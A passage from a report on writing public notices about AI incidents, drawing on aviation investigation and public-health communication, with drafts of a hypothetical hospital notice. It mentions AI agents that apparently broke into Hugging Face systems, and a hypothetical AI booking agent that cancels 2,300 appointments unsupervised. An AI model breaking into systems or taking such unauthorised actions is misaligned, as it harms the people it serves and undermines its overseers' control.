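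The commissioners' warning deserves some weight, because a long list of technical details can obscure the one that matters. But it is hard to see why investors would be worse off for knowing that a described risk had already occurred.

The SEC also allows for missing facts. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that reasonable investors would consider it important. If the company hasn't yet determined something the form asks for, it must say so and file an amendment once it knows. "We do not know yet" is therefore an expected answer, unlike on the California form. But a company that would rather wait can, within limits, delay the report by delaying its decision about whether the incident is material.

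OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in July 2026, so its lawyers had reason to read every sentence with future shareholders in mind. That scrutiny can make a statement more accurate, but it can also lead lawyers to cut a sentence that customers need, because under the Supreme Court's distinction silence is often safer than an incomplete explanation.

### How air accident investigators handle early facts

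Aviation has an international procedure for accidents that are publicly known but not yet explained. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. For most large aircraft, the investigating country sends out a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential. It must publish the final report, within 12 months if possible. If the report takes longer, the country must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

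The final report has separate parts for factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. A reader can therefore accept that a valve was open without accepting the investigators' explanation of why. The preliminary report normally contains only facts. Companies tend to mix facts and analysis in their statements about AI incidents, as OpenAI did on 21 July when it described the break-in and the models' motive together.

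On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. A month later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in its preliminary report that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing before the flight. The board did not yet say why they were missing, but the finding was enough for airlines and regulators to know what to inspect.

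The NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions take part in its investigations as "parties" because they have technical knowledge it needs. In return, they may not release investigative information to the public before the board does, or without its approval. They can still use it internally to fix a safety problem. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives.

Boeing broke these rules on 25 June 2024. At a factory briefing, one of its executives gave reporters unpublished information about the accident and discussed how missing paperwork might have led to the missing bolts. Two days later the NTSB publicly rebuked the company. Boeing remained a party to the investigation, but the NTSB barred it from seeing the investigation's information and from questioning witnesses at a hearing in August. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as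 a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug.

Boeing apologised, explaining that it had meant to make clear its own responsibility for the accident. That may well be true, and outside aviation many people would praise a company for volunteering an account of its own mistake. But Boeing was also choosing which facts to release and promoting one explanation, missing paperwork, before the board had finished investigating why the paperwork was missing. In June 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. A public that had spent a year looking for one careless worker would have misunderstood the cause.

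That finding came more than 17 months after the accident, and the delay is the procedure's most obvious drawback. Passengers, victims' families and the accused workers may wait that long for an official explanation, while the companies that know most cannot fully answer their questions. Rumours can spread during the silence. Another weakness of the party system, which RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) criticised, is that the companies that help the board may also have to defend themselves in court, so they have an interest in its conclusions.

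A report that states only facts can still mislead through what those facts imply. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025, India's preliminary report stated that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position. It added that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and that the other had denied doing so. The report named no cause, but newspapers around the world were soon discussing whether a pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called such coverage premature and speculative. Investigators who publish a fact that strongly suggests one explanation should also say which others they are still examining.

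A similar board for AI could have published a preliminary report on the Hugging Face intrusion by 12 August 2026, 30 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out and two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. The board could also have decided for itself whether to include the warnings of May and June. However, a strict ban on company statements might have stopped OpenAI from naming its models on 21 July, when other companies needed to know what such models could do. Any AI version of the rule would need to let companies issue safety warnings immediately and describe what happened, while leaving investigators to determine the cause.

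### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

No board of this kind exists for AI, so outside investigators depend on the company's permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also wanted them to establish what the agents did and whether particular training had taught them to do it. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

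The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research was the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI, which gave them transcripts of the agents' work and arranged conversations with staff. Their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how well the company had investigated it.

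OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine. Their summary gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators could not trace events back to the first warnings in May or forward to the agents' last activity inside OpenAI on 19 July.

Some of the terms protected the investigators' independence. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, as is their usual policy. They disclosed the limits of their scope and published a statement about the redactions, so readers at least knew that OpenAI had removed material. They also called OpenAI's sharing of the raw chains of thought an excellent precedent.

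Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, thought the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". He said it was still unclear what the company knew and when. He was right about the report, although the investigators had acknowledged this themselves. His criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, which chose to leave those questions out.

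| Question | NTSB investigation | METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The board | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Can investigators compel evidence? | Yes, by subpoena | No |
| Can they examine the company's decisions? | Yes | No, under the agreed scope |
| Who controls publication? | The board | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
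| How long did it take? | Over 17 months for the Alaska Airlines accident | Less than a month from announcement to publication |

Speed is an advantage, and without OpenAI's consent there would have been no outside report. But a company should not present an investigation done on such terms as a finding that it handled the incident well. It could accurately say, "Independent researchers examined what our agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not our safeguards or our response." If it said instead, "An independent investigation has reviewed the incident," many people would think somebody had checked the June warnings.

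### The dismissals of October 2026

Outside investigators also rely on employees to tell them where to look, and this puts those employees in a difficult position. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

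OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

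Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he was not allowed to share. OpenAI could also have had a valid rule and enforced it more strictly against people whose views it disliked. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, what their work with METR authorised them to say, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

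Whichever side is right about the dismissals, an employee who notices an error in a public statement about a later incident may hesitate to mention it to an outside evaluator. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in protecting customers' data and details of unrepaired security flaws. Both employees and the company would face less risk if a written rule, agreed before an investigation starts, stated what staff may tell the evaluators and who decides doubtful cases.

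California law gives such employees only limited protection. SB 53 covers certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher could have clearer protection for taking a concern to the attorney general than for taking it to the people investigating the incident.

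## How would a first public notice and its updates be written?

A first notice should say what happened, what investigators have and haven't checked, who runs the system, what people should do now, and when the next update will appear. Later updates should add findings, label guesses, and correct mistakes openly. Public health agencies have long given similar advice, because outbreaks often force officials to speak before they know the cause. Much of this advice is based on experience rather than experiments.

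### What the official guides advise

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a manual called *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (CERC). Its chapter on psychology, CDC's *CERC* (2014), advises officials to say what they know, what they don't know and how they are getting answers. They should promise only what they control. For example, they can promise to do everything possible to catch a criminal, but not that they will succeed. The chapter's reasons are that people under stress take in fewer facts, hold on to what they already believe, and compare later information with the first message they heard. The manual's introduction, CDC's *CERC* (2018), sums up the advice in six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

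WHO's outbreak guidelines (2005) recommend announcing early, even when officials know little, and telling the public that early information may change. The news will probably get out anyway, and it seems more frightening when an outsider reveals it. WHO's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017) adds a "strong" recommendation to tell the public explicitly what is uncertain.

"Strong" here means that officials should follow the recommendation everywhere, but WHO rated the evidence for it only moderate. *Evidence Syntheses to Support the Guideline on Emergency Risk Communication* (Sopory, Wilkins and colleagues, 2017), the review behind the recommendation, sorted 21 findings by research method, and only one came from research that compared groups of people. In that American research on an infectious disease, admitting uncertainty slightly lowered trust among a small share of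 people and made no difference to the rest. Two of the findings closest to the recommendation are that experts and researchers agree with it, which doesn't show how the public reacts.

"Five rules for evidence communication" (Blastland and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) comes from a different tradition. The rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation in advance. In "Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence", Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested all five together by rewriting official British messages to follow them.

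In the first experiment, 1,959 adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or the rewritten one. The two groups trusted the information about equally (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7). In the second, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power plant and trusted the rewritten message slightly more (4.92 against 4.70). In both experiments, the rewriting helped most among people who were already sceptical. But the persuasive nuclear message produced more support for the plant, so a government that judged messages by how many people agreed would have picked the less trusted one.

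CDC lists persuasion among the purposes of emergency communication, but the five rules reject it. Each position seems reasonable for a different part of a notice. A hospital should try to persuade patients to come in for dialysis, but it should not try to persuade them that it was blameless.

WHO's guidance and the five rules also differ on the purpose of communication. WHO calls trust the "overriding goal", and its more recent *Communicating uncertainty in health emergencies* repeats the phrase. The five rules are meant to give people what they need to decide how much to trust a claim.

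In its 2005 guidelines, WHO accepts that an early announcement may contain errors, but the evidence summary in its 2017 guideline links trust to avoiding rapid changes in information. An organisation can largely follow both by announcing the event at once and naming a cause only when it has evidence.

### A misleading notice made of true sentences

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to book and cancel appointments at its four hospitals. Between 1:10 and 3:40 a.m. on Monday 8 March, the agent cancels 2,300 appointments, and nobody knows why. Staff notice at 6:50 and switch the agent off at 7:15. By 10 a.m. managers know that the group had allowed the agent to cancel appointments without approval and that nobody was watching it overnight. Their engineers have checked a day of sign-ins to the booking system and nothing else.

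The press office could publish this:

> We are dealing with a technical issue that affected some appointments overnight. Our staff switched the system off within 25 minutes of noticing the problem. We have found no evidence of a cyberattack. We keep medical records in a separate system. Most of this week's appointments are going ahead as planned. We are working with the supplier to find the cause.

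| Sentence | What readers will probably believe | What the group knows |
|---|---|---|
| "A technical issue that affected some appointments" | A few bookings displayed wrongly | An AI agent cancelled 2,300 appointments |
| "Within 25 minutes of noticing" | The problem lasted about 25 minutes | The agent ran unwatched for two and a half hours, and staff noticed three hours after that |
| "No evidence of a cyberattack" | Experts have looked and ruled one out | Engineers have checked one day of sign-ins |
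| "Medical records in a separate system" | The records are safe | Nobody has checked whether the agent reached them |
| "Most of this week's appointments" | Mine is probably fine | Hundreds of this week's patients have lost their appointments |
| "Working with the supplier" | The supplier's software failed | The group gave the agent permission to cancel |

The fifth sentence could do the most direct harm, because a patient who believes it may travel two hours to a clinic that no longer expects her. The notice also doesn't tell her what to do.

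### A better first notice

With the same facts, the group could publish this instead:

> **Our AI booking system cancelled 2,300 appointments. Please check yours.**
>
> Monday 8 March, 10 a.m.
>
> Between 1:10 and 3:40 this morning, our AI booking system cancelled 2,300 appointments at our four hospitals. We do not yet know why. We are sorry, especially to those of you who have waited months for an appointment.
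>
> If you have dialysis, chemotherapy or radiotherapy today or tomorrow, come at your usual time, even if you received a cancellation message. We have staff ready to treat you. For any other appointment before 30 April, check our website or call the appointments line before you travel.
>
> Our operations department runs the system, which we bought from a supplier. We had allowed it to cancel appointments without staff approval, and nobody was watching it overnight. We had no warning until staff noticed the cancellations at 6:50 a.m. They switched the system off at 7:15.
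>
> We have checked who signed in to the booking system since Sunday morning and found nobody we did not recognise. We have not yet read the AI system's activity log, so we cannot rule out an attack. We also do not know whether the system opened or changed any medical records.
>
> Some of this may change as we learn more. We will publish an update here at 4 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have not found the cause.

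The instructions come before the explanation because some patients need them within the hour. This order differs slightly from the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice's *Template for First Message in a Public Health Emergency*, which starts with empathy, then gives the confirmed facts, the unknowns and the plan for getting answers. The template suits a spokesperson who has the audience's attention for several minutes, but a patient reading on a phone may stop after the second paragraph.

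The notice lists each unknown separately. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, argues that being specific about what is uncertain keeps readers from doubting the entire message. "The situation remains uncertain" would leave readers unsure about everything, including whether to come in for dialysis.

Some experimental evidence supports the warning that the information may change. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and colleagues reminded people that COVID-19 guidance had changed, which can reduce experts' credibility. Telling people beforehand that such changes are expected and show scientific progress limited the damage. A hospital has less justification for presenting changes this way, because its engineers are looking for a fault in its own system. The notice therefore says only that some details may change.

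The notice also avoids saying that patients are safe, because the group doesn't know whether everyone is. *Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication* calls over-reassurance probably the most common mistake officials make, and says it tends to leave frightened people more frightened. That claim is based on practitioners' judgment rather than an experiment.

Someone who has spoken to the engineers should check every sentence before publication, as CDC advises in its guidance for disease outbreaks. A careful checker would have questioned "we had no warning" in this notice, because staff noticed the cancellations at 6:50 but nobody had looked for earlier alerts.

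### The update on day five

By Friday the engineers have read the activity log and have a leading explanation. They have also found an alert that contradicts Monday's notice.

> **400 patients still need new appointments. We are testing why our AI system cancelled 2,300.**
>
> Friday 12 March, 4 p.m.
>
> We have rebooked 1,900 appointments. If you are still waiting, we will call you by 6 p.m. on Monday. If your condition gets worse before then, call your clinic.
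>
> **Confirmed**
>
> The activity log shows that the AI system made all 2,300 cancellations. A separate log shows that it changed no medical records. Our engineers and the supplier's have read both logs, but nobody independent has checked them.
>
> **Assessed**
>
> Our engineers think the system misread a notice we entered on Sunday evening, which said that one clinic would close for repairs. The system opened the notice two minutes before the first cancellation and may have applied it to other clinics. This does not explain why it cancelled no appointments at some clinics. Next week we will run a copy of the system 20 times with the notice and 20 times without it. If it cancels appointments just as often without the notice, we will withdraw this explanation.
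>
> **Unknown**
>
> We do not know whether the system read any medical records, because our logs record changes but not reading. We also do not know why nobody acted on the alert described below.
>
> **Corrected**
>
> On Monday we wrongly said that we had no warning before 6:50 a.m. The booking system sent our on-call team an alert at 1:25 a.m., and nobody acted on it.
>
> We will publish the test results, or explain why we do not have them, at 4 p.m. on Friday 19 March.

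The headline gives the bad news before the progress, because CDC's *Psychology of a Crisis* recommends stating continued concern before reassurance. It also leaves out the leading explanation. If the headline said "Closure notice led AI to cancel appointments", many people would remember that as the cause even if the tests later ruled it out.

*From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends saying what new evidence would change official advice, on the grounds that people are then less likely to mistake a revision for incompetence or manipulation. The Friday update likewise says what evidence would change the group's explanation of the cause. That evidence has to be specific, because "We will revise this explanation if new evidence emerges" would not commit the group to a revision in any particular case.

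The number of test runs matters too. If the closure notice triggers mass cancellations in only one run out of four, the fault could easily fail to appear in three runs, but the chance that it would not appear in any of 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If the system cancels nothing in any of the 40 runs, the group has to withdraw the explanation under its own rule, because the system behaved the same with and without the notice.

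The correction should also appear at the top of Monday's page, since people will keep finding that page through old links:

> Correction, Friday 12 March, 4 p.m.: We said in this notice that we had no warning before 6:50 a.m. That was wrong. The booking system sent our on-call team an alert at 1:25 a.m., and nobody acted on it. We have left the original wording below.

Restating the false claim is embarrassing, but if the group quietly replaced it with a true sentence, "staff noticed the cancellations at 6:50", most of Monday's readers would never see the change.

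Changing the instructions to patients is harder than changing the explanation. *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations* reports a trial in which participants read a public health statement that did or did not express uncertainty, and later received different advice. Expressing uncertainty at first made people who had been disinclined to follow the new advice more likely to accept it, and people who had been inclined to follow it less likely. No wording will therefore suit everyone. If the group has to withdraw the instruction "come at your usual time", it should phone the affected patients as well as publish an update.

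Nobody appears to have tested what happens when an organisation repeatedly admits uncertainty. The *Uncertainty communication* review lists this as a research gap, and it is a serious one when an investigation may take months.

### Labels that keep claims apart

The four labels in the Friday update come from Dubach, who used them to sort claims about the Hugging Face intrusion. "Confirmed" means named evidence supports the claim. "Assessed" means a named source has offered an interpretation and given evidence for it. "Unknown" means the investigation has not established the answer. "Corrected" means a later, dated statement has changed an earlier one.

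The labels only help if each sentence makes one claim. Dubach argues that access, modification and publication need separate sentences. The hospital, for example, can confirm that the agent changed no medical records, but it doesn't know whether the agent read any. "We have found no sign of harm to medical records" would merge the two and make it sound as if the hospital had also settled whether the agent read them.

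Writers can also change a claim's label too early. Even if the agent cancels appointments only in the runs with the closure notice, the claim about the notice's role on 8 March will still be an assessment, although a much stronger one.

"Assessed" is the weakest of the four words because security specialists use it for a judgment that could be wrong, but a patient may well think it means someone has checked the claim and found it true. "What we think happened" is longer but less likely to mislead.

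There seem to be no experiments on these labels. The closest evidence concerns statements about how certain a research finding is. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes parallel trials in which people read about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. In Norway, people found the information less trustworthy when it included both a plain-language statement of certainty and a margin of error. In the United States, the drop in trust was much smaller and could have been due to chance. A hospital that labels its claims may therefore lose a little trust in some of them, which is appropriate for claims marked as guesses.

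### Practical objections

Lawyers may object to the first notice because a patient who sues could quote its statement that the group let the agent cancel appointments without approval. But that permission would probably come out in a lawsuit anyway, and the notice doesn't call it negligent. The group's lawyers should remove any conclusion about fault that nobody has established. If they want to remove a fact, the press office should check that the remaining text isn't misleading. For example, naming the system's supplier without saying who set its permissions would mislead people about the supplier.

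CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* recommends saying "we are sorry" rather than "regret", which it says makes a speaker sound as if they are preparing for a lawsuit. This advice is about tone, but how a court treats an apology depends on local law, so the group should check that law before it has an incident.

Security staff may worry that details will help attackers. That concern justifies leaving out a weakness that is still open, but not the event itself. Hugging Face disclosed the two flaws in its dataset processing that had let the intruder in, and said in the same notice that it had closed them. WHO's 2005 guidelines say that people usually tolerate limits on openness if officials announce and justify them. The hospital could write, "We are leaving out some technical details until we have finished securing the system." It should not use that sentence to hide what permission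 it gave the agent, since that information would not help an attacker.

A notice can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. The obvious suspects on Monday are hackers and the supplier, and by Friday they include the employee who entered the closure notice. The group can reduce the risk by describing only what each party is known to have done. In the Friday update, it writes "we entered a notice" and doesn't identify the clinic, because colleagues there could easily guess who entered it. In Monday's notice, it mentions a supplier without naming it. Journalists may find the name within an hour, so the group should be ready to add that it has made no finding about the supplier's software. The group should also let the supplier check the facts about itself before publication, but not approve the wording.

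One drawback of the better notice is its length, about 230 words compared with about 60 for the misleading one. In the vaccine experiment by Kerr and colleagues, readers found the fuller message slightly more effort to read, although they reported understanding it equally well. Those readers had nothing at stake, and a patient who has just lost a cancer appointment may take in much less. The first 100 words of the hospital's notice therefore contain the event, the apology and all the instructions. If the notice has to be shorter, the group can move the times and the list of checks to a linked page, but "We do not yet know why" has to stay.

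Many people will see only a headline, and a journalist may write it. The group can at least make its own headline accurate and informative when read alone, unlike "Update on appointments", which is too vague. It can also give journalists a sentence that is hard to quote without the uncertainty, such as "Our AI system cancelled 2,300 appointments, and we don't yet know why". Many reports will omit the reason for doubt if it comes two paragraphs later. The group's text messages to patients need the same care, since more patients may read those than the notice.

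### What rests on experiments

Few parts of these notices have strong experimental support, and none of the experiments tested a complete notice about an AI incident.

| Part of the notice or update | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the cause is unknown | Experiments, with mixed results | Most speakers were scientists or officials who had done no harm |
| Warning that details may change | A few experiments | They concerned health guidance |
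| Describing what engineers searched | An experiment on how people judge missing evidence | The participants read short dialogues |
| Saying what the group itself did | Experiments on blame | The stories were invented and the facts were clear |
| Repeating the false claim in a correction | Several experiments | Some people may learn the false claim from the correction |
| Announcing early | Professional judgment, and experiments on disclosing bad news first | The effects on trust were small |
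| Putting instructions first | Professional judgment | The best order may depend on the audience |
| Setting a time for the next update | Professional judgment | Nobody has measured the effect of a missed deadline |
| Using labels and saying what would overturn an explanation | Professional judgment | Trials of similar wording gave mixed results |

Professional judgment has some value here because officials who have handled dozens of emergencies have seen reactions that an online survey can't reproduce, such as a crowd outside a clinic. But they rarely see what would have happened with a different notice, and they may better remember the cases that fit their advice.

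### Testing a draft on readers

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, one of the researchers behind the five rules, says communicators should check that people "are getting the right impression" (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023, *Be clear, be trustworthy*). A hospital can do a rough version of this check in 15 minutes, even on the first morning.

The press office tests the draft on five people who know nothing about the incident, such as volunteers or staff from another department. Each reads the draft for a minute and hands it back. The press office then asks what happened, who or what did it, whether it is over, whether an attack is still possible, and what a patient with an appointment on Thursday should do. Open questions have to come first, because a question like "Do you think hackers were involved?" plants the idea. At least one person should see only the headline.

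If a share *m* of all readers would misunderstand the draft in a particular way, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen test readers will do so is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With five readers, the test has an 83 percent chance of catching a mistake that 30 percent of people would make, but only a 23 percent chance of catching one that 5 percent would make, which is 115 of the hospital's 2,300 patients. Raising that 23 percent to 95 percent would take 59 readers, which is hardly possible before 10 a.m.

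The hospital can do the larger test in advance. CDC recommends trying out draft messages with different groups before any emergency, checking translations, and deciding who has to approve a statement. The hospital could write a template for "our AI system has done something we did not intend", fill it with invented details and test it on 60 patients, including some who read it in a second language. It would need more patients to find out which of two versions misleads fewer people. If one version misleads 40 percent of readers and the other 20 percent, a randomized comparison needs roughly 80 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

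The press office should count how many test readers come away with false beliefs, as well as asking whether the draft seems trustworthy. Readers might rate a misleading notice highly because it is short and calm. If three out of five readers then wrongly say that experts have ruled out an attack, the press office needs to rewrite the notice.
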